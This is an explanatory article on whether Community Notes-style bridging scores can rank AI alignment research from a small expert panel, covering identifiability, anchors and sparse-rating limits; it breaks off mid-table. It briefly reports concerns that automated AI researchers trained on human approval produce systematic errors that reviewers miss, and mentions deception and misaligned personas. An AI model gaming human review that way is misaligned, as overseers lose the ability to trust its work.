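# Can bridging scores be estimated reliably from a small pool of expert raters?

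## What is a bridging score, and why compute one from expert ratings?

A bridging score measures how much people approve of an item after a statistical model subtracts the effect of which camp each person belongs to. An item scores well only if people who usually disagree with each other approve of it. The best-known use is Community Notes on the social network X (formerly Twitter), where volunteers write short notes under misleading posts and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or not. X shows a note to the public only when raters who usually disagree have found it helpful.

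The same statistics could rank other work on which experts disagree, such as research on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, including systems that may become more capable than their makers. The raters would be a few dozen specialists from rival schools, each with time to rate only a few pieces of research. It is unclear whether a model that works on millions of ratings still works on a few hundred. No published study appears to have fitted such a model to alignment researchers' ratings, so the evidence comes from statistical theory, Community Notes data, simulations and expert panels in other fields.

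### Why alignment research needs expert judges

AI systems already do part of this research. According to Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the company's Claude model found fixes for all ten known alignment failures it worked on. The fixes improved scores on the target benchmarks (standard tests) without degrading the repaired models' abilities. On deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the safety gap, compared with 20% for human researchers. These are the company's own figures, and they come from an area where results are fairly easy to check. Anthropic says it started there partly because public benchmarks were available, and it contrasts this work with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows.

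*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) explains what makes the remaining tasks hard. It places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as a mathematical proof, has a verifiable answer on which experts reliably agree. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's findings imply, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Alignment has many fuzzy tasks because nobody can safely test directly whether a powerful system will do harm once people rely on it. Researchers instead use stand-ins, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and someone then has to judge how much these show about the risk of harm.

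Joe Carlsmith makes a similar distinction in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He thinks a lot of alignment research looks like normal science, which people evaluate rather well. Another part, which he calls conceptual research, can't rely on experiments or formal proofs, and people evaluate it mainly by thinking about it. He puts philosophy and futurism in the same category and notes that people have a weak record of reaching consensus in such domains. He also notes that alignment is a young field with few experts who could give feedback.

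If AI systems produce this kind of work in quantity, experts will have to judge which of it is good. Bowkis and colleagues object that human judgement has systematic flaws on hard-to-supervise tasks, so approval does not show that a result is correct. A bridging score answers only part of this objection. It can remove errors that differ between camps, but not mistakes that every camp shares.

### Where the schools differ

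A "school" here is a group of alignment researchers who share views on which problems and methods matter. Some disputes between schools are easy to find in print.

One disagreement is over whether people can check an automated researcher's work at all. In the post *Alignment is not solved*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike is optimistic because a system about as good as human researchers would be working in their area of expertise, so they will be able to read and understand what it does. Bowkis and colleagues expect its output to contain systematic errors that reviewers miss, partly because training on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers would catch and leaves the others.

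Researchers also disagree about how much weight to give the successes so far. Evan Hubinger argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that developers have met only the easy version of the problem, since every misaligned persona that has appeared in a model so far was easy for people to verify as misaligned. In an appendix, Carlsmith considers common arguments that empirical methods are inadequate for solving alignment, and does not find them decisive. An expert persuaded by those arguments might give a low mark to a careful paper that reduces deception on a benchmark, while a colleague who trusts experiments might give it a high one.

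Another question is whether automating alignment research is the right thing to push for. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* raised the risk that research into making AI more capable is inherently easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment. The commenter proposed slowing capabilities research through law or social pressure.

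An axis of disagreement among experts could plausibly represent these disputes. We won't know whether experts' ratings of actual papers would split along them until somebody collects the ratings.

### Why a plain average rewards the larger school

Suppose four experts, three from school A and one from school B, rate two papers from 0 to 10. Paper 1 uses a method that school A favours and school B thinks is a dead end. Paper 2 is decent work that the schools don't disagree about.

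| | Paper 1 | Paper 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 (school A) | 9 | 6 |
| Expert 2 (school A) | 9 | 6 |
| Expert 3 (school A) | 9 | 6 |
| Expert 4 (school B) | 1 | 6 |
| Plain average | 7 | 6 |
| Average of the two schools' averages | 5 | 6 |

Paper 1 wins on the plain average, but that result depends on the panel's makeup. If the panel had included three members of school B and one of school A, and each school's opinions had stayed the same, paper 1 would have averaged 3 and lost badly. If each school counts equally, paper 2 wins whichever school has more members on the panel.

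Community Notes started with a rule that had the same weakness. In *The Making of Community Notes* (Baxter, Coleman and colleagues), an interview with the system's builders, Keith Coleman recalls that during the pilot a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful". A camp large enough to supply 84% of a note's ratings could satisfy that rule on its own.

Averaging ratings within schools and then across them, as in the last row of the table, would be enough if every expert identified with one school and rated every paper. In practice, some experts fall between schools or refuse to be labeled, and each rates a different small set of papers. X does not ask its raters for their politics either. Jay Baxter, the machine-learning engineer who led the work on the algorithm, explains in the interview that it uses only people's rating histories. It looks for notes rated helpful by people who disagreed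 about earlier ones.

### The model, term by term

The technique is matrix factorization, which recommender systems use to guess what a customer will like. It treats the ratings as a large table with a row for each rater and a column for each item, most of whose cells are empty, and describes every filled cell with the same short formula:

r = c + b + q + u × v + noise

These letters follow Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?*; other papers use different symbols for the same model. The terms are:

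- r, the rating that one person gives one item.
- c, the general level of ratings, a single number for the whole table.
- b, the rater's leniency. Some people mark everything high and some mark everything low.
- q, the item's quality, meaning the approval that leniency and viewpoint do not explain. This is the bridging score.
- u, the rater's position on the axis of disagreement, and v, the item's lean along the same axis. If both have the same sign, the product u × v is positive and raises the rating. If the signs differ, it lowers the rating.
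- noise, whatever is left, such as a hasty reading or a bad afternoon. Its standard deviation is σ.

In the example with four experts, one set of values that reproduces all eight ratings is c = 5.5, b = 0 for everyone, u = 1 for school A and u = −1 for school B. Paper 1 then has lean 4 and quality −0.5, and paper 2 has lean 0 and quality 0.5. School A's mark for paper 1 is 5.5 − 0.5 + 4 = 9, and school B's is 5.5 − 0.5 − 4 = 1. These values put the neutral point halfway between the two schools, a choice that the ratings alone do not determine.

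*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) describes the quality estimate as the average of what remains after subtracting c, the product u × v and the rater's leniency from each rating of an item. For paper 1, the remainder is −0.5 for all four experts, which means they agree about the paper once its lean is removed.

On real data a computer has to find all these numbers at once. It searches for the values that make the following sum, the loss, as small as possible:

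Σ(r − r̂)² + 0.15 × (c² + Σb² + Σq²) + 0.03 × (Σu² + Σv²)

Here r̂ is the rating that the formula predicts without noise, and the first sum covers only ratings that people gave. The other two parts are regularization, a penalty on large values that pulls poorly measured numbers toward zero. The weights 0.15 and 0.03 come from *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced the system under its original name. The penalty on quality is deliberately five times as high as the penalty on lean, so that the model uses quality to explain only what viewpoint cannot.

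A small calculation shows how strong the effect is. Community Notes codes "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. Suppose a note receives four "helpful" ratings from people for whom c and b together predict 0.5, so that each rating is 0.5 above expectation, and the raters' positions are held fixed. If all four raters are at u = 1, a positive lean fits their ratings as well as quality does, with a fifth of the penalty. The loss is smallest at a lean of about 0.41 and a quality of about 0.08. If two raters are at u = 1 and two at u = −1, any lean that raises the prediction for one pair lowers it by the same amount for the other. Lean therefore stays at zero, and quality rises to about 0.48.

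In the 2022 version, a note with q of at least 0.40 was labeled "currently rated helpful", a note at −0.08 or below counted as not helpful, and notes in between needed more ratings. In this calculation, the note with support from both sides passes the 0.40 threshold. The note with support from only one side falls far below it, despite having just as many "helpful" ratings and no complaints. A recommender system would use u × v to show that note to people who share its lean, whereas Community Notes estimates u × v only to remove it from the note's score.

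The formula has one axis, so it can remove only one kind of disagreement. X keeps to one axis to avoid overfitting, or fitting noise, according to its documentation. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the basic model to X's full public data, allowing a second axis, and found that one was too few. Besides the left-right division, they found a second, which they interpret as trust in institutions. The alignment disputes above may not fall along a single axis either.

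### From X's raters to forty experts

Wojcik and colleagues built the model to pick out notes that improve readers' understanding of a misleading post and that people across the political spectrum find helpful. Ratings alone could not show whether the notes improved understanding, so they tested the selected notes on people outside the rater pool. In a survey of 7,387 Twitter users, those who saw a note chosen by the matrix factorization were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than those who saw no note. For notes chosen by the old supermajority rule, the figure was 22%. This is good evidence that the method works for notes on Twitter. A similar test for alignment research would need an independent way to tell which research is right, and we ask experts because we don't have one.

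Wojcik and colleagues had sparse data by X's later standards. After 45 weeks, the pilot had 7,544 raters and 15,368 notes, but half of the notes had four ratings or fewer, and the median rater had rated eight notes. They call estimation from such sparse data "noisy and under-determined". They kept only notes with at least 5 ratings and raters with at least 10, which left 3,261 raters. A later filter for rater quality removed roughly half of those.

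The system has since grown much larger. Goyal and colleagues used 44.99 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election, and Andreou and Sirivianos used 212.9 million from a June 2026 snapshot. The last column of the table below describes a much smaller panel, in which 40 alignment experts each rate 8 pieces of research.

| | Birdwatch pilot, unfiltered | X, May–October 2024 | X, June 2026 | Example panel |
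|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 7,544 | 412,381 | 1,067,909 | 40 |
| Items | 15,368 | 365,431 | 2,334,630 | 32 to 80 |
| Ratings | 160,677 | 44.99 million | 212.9 million | 320 |
| Ratings per rater (mean) | 21 | 109 | 199 | 8 |
| Ratings per item (mean) | 10 | 123 | 91 | 10 to 4 |

The panel of 40 experts, each giving eight ratings, is an assumption chosen to make the numbers easy to work through, not an estimate of how many qualified experts exist. Its 320 ratings could cover 32 pieces of research ten times each, or 80 pieces four times each. The 2024 dataset has about 140,000 times as many ratings. Eight ratings per expert equals the median in the Birdwatch pilot, but Wojcik and colleagues required at least ten before including a rater in the model, so their filter would remove all 40 experts.

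## Do the ratings determine which research is better?

Even if every expert on a panel rated every piece of research without any noise, their ratings would not determine which research is better. Several different answers would fit the ratings perfectly, so more ratings of the same kind couldn't show which answer is right. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability. Gamba and colleagues worked out what it means for bridging scores. Their evidence is proofs and simulated ratings, because with real ratings nobody knows the true qualities that a score should match.

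### Two rankings from one table

In the formula r = c + b + q + u × v, the product u × v vanishes for a rater at position zero, so that person's ratings rank items purely by quality. Finding the quality ranking therefore comes down to finding which position is really zero. The ratings don't show this, because anyone can move the zero without changing a single rating. Subtract some number γ from every rater's position, and add γ times the lean to every item's quality:

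u′ = u − γ

q′ = q + γv

The new values predict q′ + u′v = q + γv + uv − γv = q + uv, exactly as before.

Gamba and colleagues illustrate this with two fact-checking notes and three raters, setting c and b to zero. Note A has quality 0.8 and leans left (v = −1). Note B has quality 0.6 and leans right (v = 1). The ratings are:

| Rater | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left, u = −0.5 | 1.30 | 0.10 |
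| Neutral, u = 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Far right, u = 2 | −1.20 | 2.60 |

Now take γ = 1. The raters move to −1.5, −1 and 1, note A's quality becomes −0.2, and note B's becomes 1.6. The middle rater, now at −1, still gives note A −0.2 + (−1)(−1) = 0.8 and note B 1.6 + (−1)(1) = 0.6, and the other four ratings also stay the same. But note B now looks far better than note A, and any γ above 0.1 is enough to reverse their order.

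The same thing happens in the example with four experts, where school A is at 1, school B is at −1, and only paper 1 has a lean. Every row below fits all eight ratings perfectly. The scores include the general level c, which puts them on the original scale from 0 to 10.

| γ | Viewpoint treated as neutral | Paper 1 | Paper 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | School B | 1 | 6 |
| 0 | Halfway between the schools | 5 | 6 |
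| 0.25 | A little toward school A | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | The average member of the panel | 7 | 6 |
| 1 | School A | 9 | 6 |

The anchor is the position that the model treats as neutral. With school A at 1 and school B at −1, an anchor at γ gives school A's mean rating a weight of (1 + γ)/2 and school B's a weight of (1 − γ)/2. The row for γ = 0.5 therefore gives school A three quarters of the weight, so it matches the plain average from a panel with three members of school A and one of school B.

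### Why only one of the five symmetries matters

Gamba and colleagues prove that there are exactly five independent ways to change the model's numbers while keeping every predicted rating:

- Move the zero of the rater scale by γ, as above.
- Move the zero of the item scale. Subtract a constant from every lean, and add that constant times u to each rater's leniency.
- Stretch one scale and shrink the other, by multiplying every u by some number and dividing every v by it.
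- Take a constant out of the general level c and add it to every rater's leniency.
- Take a constant out of c and add it to every item's quality.

Three of these changes don't affect quality, and adding the same constant to every item's quality can't change the order. Moving the zero of the rater scale can change the order, because it adds γv to each item's quality, and γv depends on the item's lean.

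Political scientists have long faced the same ambiguity when they use votes to place legislators on a scale. *ℓ₀-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation* (2025) describes a common convention of giving the legislators' positions a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then using party information to decide which end is which. The choice of zero is harmless when comparing legislators, because moving it doesn't change their order. But it matters for a bridging score, which ranks the items, because their order depends on where the zero is.

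A better algorithm would not help. For any two items with different leans, some value of γ reverses their order without changing any ratings. A procedure that uses only the ratings must return the same ranking in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Educational testing has a version of this problem. *Accounting for Measurement Bias* (2025) finds that, in a model for ranking countries by test results, the usual constraints do not determine a separate shift for each group, so the analyst must add a further assumption.

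The ratings do determine some comparisons. Papers with the same lean keep their order whatever the anchor. If both schools prefer paper X to paper Y, X comes out ahead at every anchor between the schools, because any weighted average of their ratings favours it. Only an anchor outside that range could reverse the order. The anchor therefore decides the order when the schools disagree about which paper is better, which is when a bridging score is supposed to help.

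### Where the model puts the anchor

Matrix factorization nevertheless returns a single ranking. Andreou and Sirivianos describe zero on X's scale as the neutral midpoint, but it is the penalties in the loss that put zero where it is. All shifts fit the ratings equally well, so the computer picks the one with the smallest penalty. Write λu for the penalty weight on rater positions and λq for the weight on quality. The part of the penalty that depends on γ is then:

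λu Σ(u − γ)² + λq Σ(q + γv)²

The first sum is smallest when γ equals the mean rater position, μ. If quality and lean are uncorrelated across items, the second sum is smallest when γ is zero. Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives a compromise:

γ = μ / (1 + (λq/λu) × (m/n) × V)

Here m and n are the numbers of items and raters, and V is the average of v². If the penalties are equal, there are as many items as raters, and V = 1, then the anchor is at half the mean rater position. The full theorem also lets the computer stretch one scale and shrink the other, which changes the fraction somewhat but always keeps it between 0 and 1.

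The model recovers the correct order for every possible set of items only if the mean rater position is zero. Gamba and colleagues compare this to Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a majority vote finds the truth when the voters are unbiased on average. With an unbalanced pool, a particular ranking may still be correct, because two items swap places only if the better one's lead is smaller than γ times the difference in their leans. In the example with two notes, the mean rater position is 0.5 and equal penalties put the anchor at about 0.26. The estimated quality is then 0.54 for note A and 0.86 for note B, so the model ranks note B first even though note A is better.

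A plain average from the same raters would have put the anchor at the full mean, 0.5. An unbalanced pool thus produces a bridging score somewhere between true quality and the plain average. The penalty weights, which look like routine tuning settings, determine where the score falls and therefore how much the majority's taste counts. When Gamba and colleagues raised the quality penalty from a tenth of the position penalty to ten times it, in simulated pools with a mean position of 2, one estimate of the anchor fell from 1.69 to 0.04. Goyal and colleagues' variant of the model also relies on penalties and sign constraints to select one of many equivalent solutions.

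### How much the assumptions matter

The theorem assumes a complete table of noiseless ratings, very light penalties, and raters who judge exactly as the formula describes. It also assumes that leniency is unrelated to school and that quality is unrelated to lean.

Noise matters least. It makes the estimates less precise, but Gamba and colleagues show that the anchor stays near the same fraction of the mean as the ratings become more exact. An unbalanced pool therefore gives the wrong order even when its ratings are precise.

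The assumption that quality and lean are uncorrelated is harder to accept for research, because one school may be right about which methods work. If school A's papers really are better on average, quality and lean are correlated, and Σ(q + γv)² is smallest at the γ that removes this correlation from the estimates, rather than at γ = 0. A model with a heavy quality penalty would then set its neutral point at the viewpoint from which neither school's work is better on average, erasing a real difference between the schools. Anchoring at the mean rater doesn't depend on this assumption. Gamba and colleagues conclude that the method naturally aggregates preferences, and that finding the truth is a special case.

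The theory was tested on simulated pools of 101 raters and 100 items. Rater positions had a standard deviation of 1 around a mean that ranged from −2 to 2. Quality and lean were independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5. The anchor was about half the mean position when the mean was near zero, and a smaller fraction of it at the extremes. At a mean of 2, the theory predicts an anchor of 0.80, and two ways of estimating it gave 0.72 and 0.78. The anchor still moved with the mean when the only ratings were "helpful" and "not helpful".

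The simulations also included raters who don't judge the way the formula assumes. The table shows how far the total quality of the ten top-scored items fell below that of the ten best items.

| How the simulated raters judge | Balanced pool | Mean position of 2 or −2 |
|---|---|---|
| By the model's own formula | 0.7% | 21.1% |
| By distance: −(u − v)² replaces uv | 13.7% | 15.8% |
| With an extra term, 0.3u²v² | 12.3% | 50.4% |
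| With a second axis that the model omits | 0.5% | 44.2% |

A mean position of 2 is two standard deviations from neutral, an extreme imbalance, so the last column overstates how badly a carelessly recruited panel would do. The failures in the balanced pool are more worrying, because better recruitment can't fix them. The distance rule assumes that raters like work close to their own views, which seems plausible for experts. The term −(u − v)² expands to −u² + 2uv − v². The model can fit −u² as leniency and 2uv as agreement between rater and item, but −v² can only be fitted as quality. This lowers the score of every item with a strong lean, however good the item is.

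The second axis did almost no harm in a balanced pool, but the simulated raters were balanced on that axis too. Ratings can't determine where zero lies on any axis, so a panel needs to be balanced on all of them. A panel split evenly between people who trust experiments and people who don't could still consist mostly of enthusiasts for automating alignment research.

The items don't need to be balanced as carefully as the raters. Gamba and colleagues also varied the items' mean lean from −2 to 2 while keeping the raters balanced, and neither the anchor nor the quality of the selected items changed systematically. A reading list made up mostly of one school's papers would not by itself bias the scores.

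### What this does to a panel of thirty

On X, a skewed anchor would come mainly from raters choosing whether to take part, and Gamba and colleagues think such a skew is likely. A small panel has the same problem, and its anchor can also be skewed by chance because it has so few raters.

If a field splits evenly between a school at 1 and a school at −1, the mean position of 30 randomly recruited experts has a standard deviation of 1/√30, or about 0.18. About one in ten such panels would split 20 to 10 or more unevenly. With 412,381 raters, the number in the 2024 Community Notes data, the standard deviation would be below 0.002.

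If the panel splits exactly 20 to 10, the mean position is 0.33. With equal penalties, 30 items and an average squared lean of 1, the anchor is about 0.17. The model adds 0.17 to the score of an item with lean 1 and subtracts 0.17 from the score of an item with lean −1, so the smaller school's paper has to be better by more than 0.34 to rank higher. If quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the model ranks about one in ten pairs of papers with these opposite leans in the wrong order. A plain average from the same panel gets nearly one in five wrong.

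That is a real improvement on averaging, and some settings shrink the anchor further. When the loss sums the penalty over items, as the Community Notes loss does, adding items gives the quality penalty more weight. The anchor would fall to about 0.14 with twice as many items as raters, and to about 0.11 with five times as many. With 30 items and the Community Notes weights, which penalize quality five times as heavily as position, it would be about 0.06.

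Penalizing quality more heavily helps when a panel is known to be lopsided, but it slightly increases the typical error for a randomly recruited panel of 30. In a set of 30 items, quality and lean will correlate somewhat by chance even if they are unrelated in the field as a whole. If both have a standard deviation of 1, their chance covariance has a standard deviation of about 0.18, the same as the mean position of 30 raters. A heavier quality penalty makes the anchor follow this covariance more closely. Taking both sources of error together, the anchor of a random panel would typically be about 0.13 from zero with equal penalties and about 0.16 with the Community Notes weights.

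Removing raters also changes their mean position, which moves the anchor. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reran X's open-source algorithm with different pools of raters and found that changing the pool changed which notes the system displayed. It describes the system as structurally unstable. A small minority of users supplied a disproportionate share of the ratings, and these users were more politically polarized than other contributors. The study doesn't show that a moving anchor caused the changes, because changing the raters also changes how many ratings each note has and who gave them. With 30 experts, a few dropouts from one school could affect scores both by moving the anchor and by changing the number and source of the ratings.

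### Information from outside the ratings

Gamba and colleagues suggest three kinds of extra information, each of which carries over to research with some difficulty.

One option is a set of items that experts have already labeled, which fixes the anchor to those experts' perspective. Even a single reliable comparison helps. In the two-note example, knowing that note A is better than note B rules out every γ of 0.1 or more. On X, professional fact-checkers can supply the labels, but in alignment research the raters are already the experts, so a label from another alignment researcher would only add another school's view. Old research whose claims later proved right or wrong would make better reference items, if enough of it exists. Political scientists sometimes fix the positions of raters instead. *Operationalizing Legislative Bodies* (2022) describes doing this with "anchor legislators"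 whose politics are already known.

A direct marker of quality also helps, because moving the zero point doesn't change it. The marker might be whether a fact-checking note cites sources, or, for research, whether a proof passes verification or an experiment replicates. Such markers are most common for tasks with clear criteria for success, which need expert ratings least.

The third suggestion is to require high approval from both sides. An item can meet that requirement only if its quality is high and its lean is small, and with a small lean the anchor hardly matters. According to Andreou and Sirivianos, X's deployed system already has a check of this sort, which requires a note's lean to be below 0.5 in either direction. A simpler version uses no model. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) defines a statement's bridging score as the lower of two groups' approval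 rates, so group size doesn't affect it. In the example with four experts, the corresponding scores are 1 for paper 1 and 6 for paper 2.

Such a rule could favour vague work that each school can read in its own way. The same study tested this on four datasets from Pol.is, a platform where people vote on short statements, and found either no correlation or a negative one between how ambiguous a statement was and how well it bridged. This is only mild reassurance, because research papers are longer and more technical than Pol.is statements.

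Requiring approval from both sides has other problems. With schools at 1 and −1, the lower of their two ratings is c + q − |v|, so an excellent paper that one school dismisses will score badly even if the other school is right about it. The rule also works only if the schools use the rating scale in the same way. If school B marks everything three points lower than school A, its rating will nearly always be the lower one, and it will effectively decide the ranking alone.

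### What "neutral between schools" could mean

On X, the designers could rely on the familiar idea of a political centre. Alignment research has no equally familiar centre, and there are at least three candidates for its neutral point.

"Neutral" could mean halfway between the schools, so that each school counts equally. This keeps a large school from outweighing a small one, but somebody has to decide what counts as a school. If ten people with an unusual view get the same weight as two hundred others, a group can gain influence by declaring itself separate. The halfway point also moves if one school becomes more extreme.

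"Better" could instead mean better in the judgment of the average researcher in the field, with each person counted equally. A random sample of experts would then be the right panel, and its anchor should be at the field's mean rather than at the midpoint between schools. This definition gives the larger school more weight, which may be reasonable if people joined it because its arguments are better, but less so if they joined because it had more jobs.

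Gamba and colleagues' theorem defines the neutral rater more strictly, as the one whose ratings rank items by their true quality. This rater need not fall between the schools. If one school is right about which methods will keep powerful AI systems safe, its members may already be at the true zero, and a panel balanced by membership would pull the scores away from the truth. Gamba and colleagues also mention the option of treating quality as a family of equally valid standards instead of a single truth, and choosing among them with an explicit rule about whose preferences count. That is easier to defend for notes on political posts than for research meant to prevent harm, where some methods will work and others won't.

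For a funder or laboratory that wants to use the scores, the halfway point is probably the easiest choice to explain. An organiser who knows each expert's school can recruit equal numbers from each. The resulting score would show which research does well when both schools count equally. It would measure correctness only to the extent that neither school is closer to the truth than the other.

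## How many ratings does the model need, and who must rate what?

Choosing an anchor settles whose viewpoint counts as neutral, but the model still has to use a mostly empty table of ratings to estimate where each expert stands and which way each paper leans. If the 40 experts in the example panel each rate eight of 60 papers, 87% of the cells are empty. Whether those 320 ratings are enough depends on how many papers they cover, which experts rate the same papers, and how strongly the schools disagree compared with the noise. Most of the evidence on this is mathematical theory, and the rest comes from one large study of Community Notes data.

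### Counting the unknowns

The formula r = c + b + q + u × v has one general level, two numbers for each rater (leniency and position) and two for each item (quality and lean). With n raters and m items, that makes 2n + 2m + 1 numbers. Because of the five symmetries that Gamba and colleagues identified, the ratings can determine at most 2n + 2m − 4 of them. For 40 experts and 320 ratings, the count looks like this:

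| Papers | Ratings per paper | Numbers to determine |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 10 | 140 |
| 60 | 5.3 | 196 |
| 122 | 2.6 | 320 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 476 |

With 200 papers, the panel is 156 ratings short. Infinitely many sets of values then fit the ratings equally well, and they differ in more than the choice of anchor. Regularization still produces a single answer, but for many papers the penalty will affect that answer more than the experts' ratings do. If the organiser spreads the ratings evenly, 80 of the 200 papers get only one rating each, which isn't enough to estimate both a paper's quality and its lean.

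If ratings had no noise, 320 of them could cover 122 papers. All 40 experts would first rate the same two papers, which must differ in lean. The difference between an expert's two marks depends on the expert's position but not on their leniency, so these 80 ratings place everyone on the axis. The other 240 ratings would cover 120 more papers, each rated by two experts at different positions. Two marks give two equations, which are enough to solve for a paper's quality and lean.

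This design is unsuitable for a real panel because each expert's position would depend on the difference between two noisy ratings, and an error in that position would affect the estimates for every other paper the expert rated. The figure of 122 is the maximum with perfect ratings, so a real panel has to stay well below it.

### Why the schools must share papers

Having enough ratings doesn't help if they are in the wrong cells. Suppose each school rates only its own papers:

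| | Paper 1 | Paper 2 | Paper 3 | Paper 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A1 | 8 | 6 | – | – |
| Expert A2 | 9 | 7 | – | – |
| Expert B1 | – | – | 5 | 4 |
| Expert B2 | – | – | 6 | 5 |

Papers 1 and 2 have higher marks, but that could be because school A's experts mark generously. If we add 3 to the quality of papers 3 and 4 and subtract 3 from the leniency of both school B experts, all eight ratings stay the same. Recruiting more experts to each school wouldn't help if they also rated only their own school's papers.

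If papers had no lean, one rating in a blank cell would be enough to join the two halves of the table, because it would show how lenient one school is relative to the other. With leans, each half also has its own anchor, zero for leans and scale for positions, so joining them takes at least four ratings in the blank cells. Counting gives the same minimum, since four experts and four papers have 12 numbers to determine and the table has eight ratings.

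Even when the rest of the table is well connected, it can also be impossible to separate a single paper's quality from its lean. If all its raters are at u = 1, we can estimate only the sum of the two from their ratings. The Community Notes weights then assign most of that sum to lean, as with the note that only one camp rated helpful. Each paper needs raters at different positions to get a usable score, and the distance between those positions affects the score's precision.

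Experts who choose which papers to rate may well pick ones close to their own work, which would make the table more like the pattern above. An organiser can prevent this by assigning the papers.

### What the theory of incomplete tables guarantees

Filling in a table from some of its cells is known as matrix completion. The table's rank is the number of products like u × v needed to describe it. *A Characterization of Deterministic Sampling Patterns for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (Pimentel-Alarcón, Boston and Nowak, 2015) identifies which patterns of gaps leave only finitely many possible tables, assuming no noise. In a table of rank r, a column with r filled cells can be completed once the structure shared by all columns is known, but it reveals nothing about that structure. A column with r + 1 filled cells puts one constraint on the shared structure. The constraints must also be spread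 widely enough that they don't repeat each other.

For a table of rank 1, their condition amounts to requiring that shared items link all the raters, either directly or through other raters. Almost every rank-1 table that meets this condition has a unique completion. The example with two separate schools does not meet it.

A rule similar to the one about columns applies to the bridging formula. A paper's first two ratings are used to estimate its own quality and lean, so only the third and later ratings constrain the experts' leniency and positions. With 40 experts, there are 76 leniency and position numbers to determine. With 60 papers, 200 of the 320 ratings are third or later. With 200 papers and an even spread, no paper has a third rating, so the model can fit the ratings exactly without determining any expert's position.

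Pimentel-Alarcón and colleagues also provide a quick computer check of whether a pattern of filled cells meets a sufficient condition. An organiser could adapt this check to the bridging formula and use it to test a rating plan before sending out any papers. But passing the test doesn't solve the estimation problem. *Matrix Completion from General Deterministic Sampling Patterns* (2023) notes that algebraic criteria like this don't come with a practical algorithm for finding the solution.

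Other results assume that the gaps are random, but they are of little use for small panels. Pimentel-Alarcón and colleagues prove that completion succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε if there are enough columns and each has at least 12 × (ln(d/ε) + 1) filled cells, where d is the number of rows. For 40 experts and a 5% chance of failure, this requires about 92 ratings per paper, which is more than 40 experts can provide. A panel would need slightly more than 100 experts to meet the condition, and nearly all of them would have to rate each paper. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a smaller panel may still succeed.

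The standard bounds for noisy tables have a similar limitation. *Iterative Collaborative Filtering for Sparse Matrix Estimation* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2017) summarises them for a table with n rows and n columns. The average squared error shrinks to zero as n grows if the chance that a cell is filled is at least on the order of r × log(n)/n, so the number of ratings per person would need to grow only with the logarithm of n. But the bounds assume random gaps and independent noise, and they omit a constant factor that could be large at n = 40.

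*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that if contributors report their honest impressions, the Community Notes formula gives consistent estimates of note helpfulness, meaning that their errors vanish as the data grow. The proof gets a unique answer by centring the model's parameters, which amounts to treating the average rater as neutral. It supports the method at X's scale but doesn't establish how large the errors are in a table of 40 by 60.

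Borgs and colleagues also explain that sparse tables make it hard to tell whether two people think alike. The natural way is to compare their ratings of the same items, but most pairs have no item in common. If each expert rates eight papers drawn at random from 200, about 72% of pairs share none. With 60 papers, about 29% share none and another 42% share only one. Borgs and colleagues compare such pairs indirectly, through chains of other raters and items. A small panel has fewer chains, and each rating in a chain adds noise.

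### When the camps show through the noise

Counting equations shows whether an exact fit is possible, but a panel can learn something useful without one. An exact fit lets a paper's quality and lean be as extreme as needed, so it can always explain two ratings of that paper. Assuming that most papers have moderate values is more reasonable, and regularization does roughly that. Under that assumption, two experts who keep giving similar ratings are probably in the same camp, even if nobody else rated those papers. So 320 ratings on 200 papers could still reveal the main division among the experts if it is strong enough.

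*The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2011) gives a formula for how strong a u × v product must be to be recovered from noise. The paper adds one such product to a large table of random noise and estimates it by singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the product that best fits a table. The estimated positions correlate with the true ones if the product is above a certain strength. Below that strength, the decomposition still returns a position for everyone, but in the limit of large tables the correlation with the truth is zero.

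In their notation, the noise in each cell has variance 1/m, the product has strength θ, and recovery requires θ > (n/m)^(1/4). To apply this to ratings, write camp variance for the average of (u × v)² over the table, and noise variance for σ². After rescaling, θ² equals n times the ratio of camp variance to noise variance, and the condition for a complete table becomes:

√(nm) × (camp variance / noise variance) > 1

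Now suppose that only a random fraction p of the cells have ratings, and put zeros in the rest. This multiplies the product by p, so its variance falls by p², while the noise variance falls only by p. The ratio on the left therefore shrinks by a factor of p, which is the number of ratings divided by nm. That gives a rule of thumb:

(number of ratings / √(nm)) × (camp variance / noise variance) > 1

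The first factor is the geometric mean of the ratings per expert and the ratings per paper. With 60 papers it is about 6.5, so the panel can detect the division between camps only if camp variance is more than 0.15 times noise variance. With 200 papers it is about 3.6, and the ratio must exceed 0.28. Suppose experts mark from 0 to 10, the noise in their marks has a standard deviation of two points, and the camps' positions are 1 and −1. The two camps' marks for the same paper must then typically differ by more than about 1.6 points with 60 papers, and about 2.1 points with 200.

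Estimates can still be inaccurate above the threshold. The next table shows the correlations between estimated and true values, calculated by applying Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's formulas to the panel's 320 ratings, with the same adjustment for gaps.

| Camp variance / noise variance | Positions, 60 papers | Leans, 60 papers | Positions, 200 papers | Leans, 200 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
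| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
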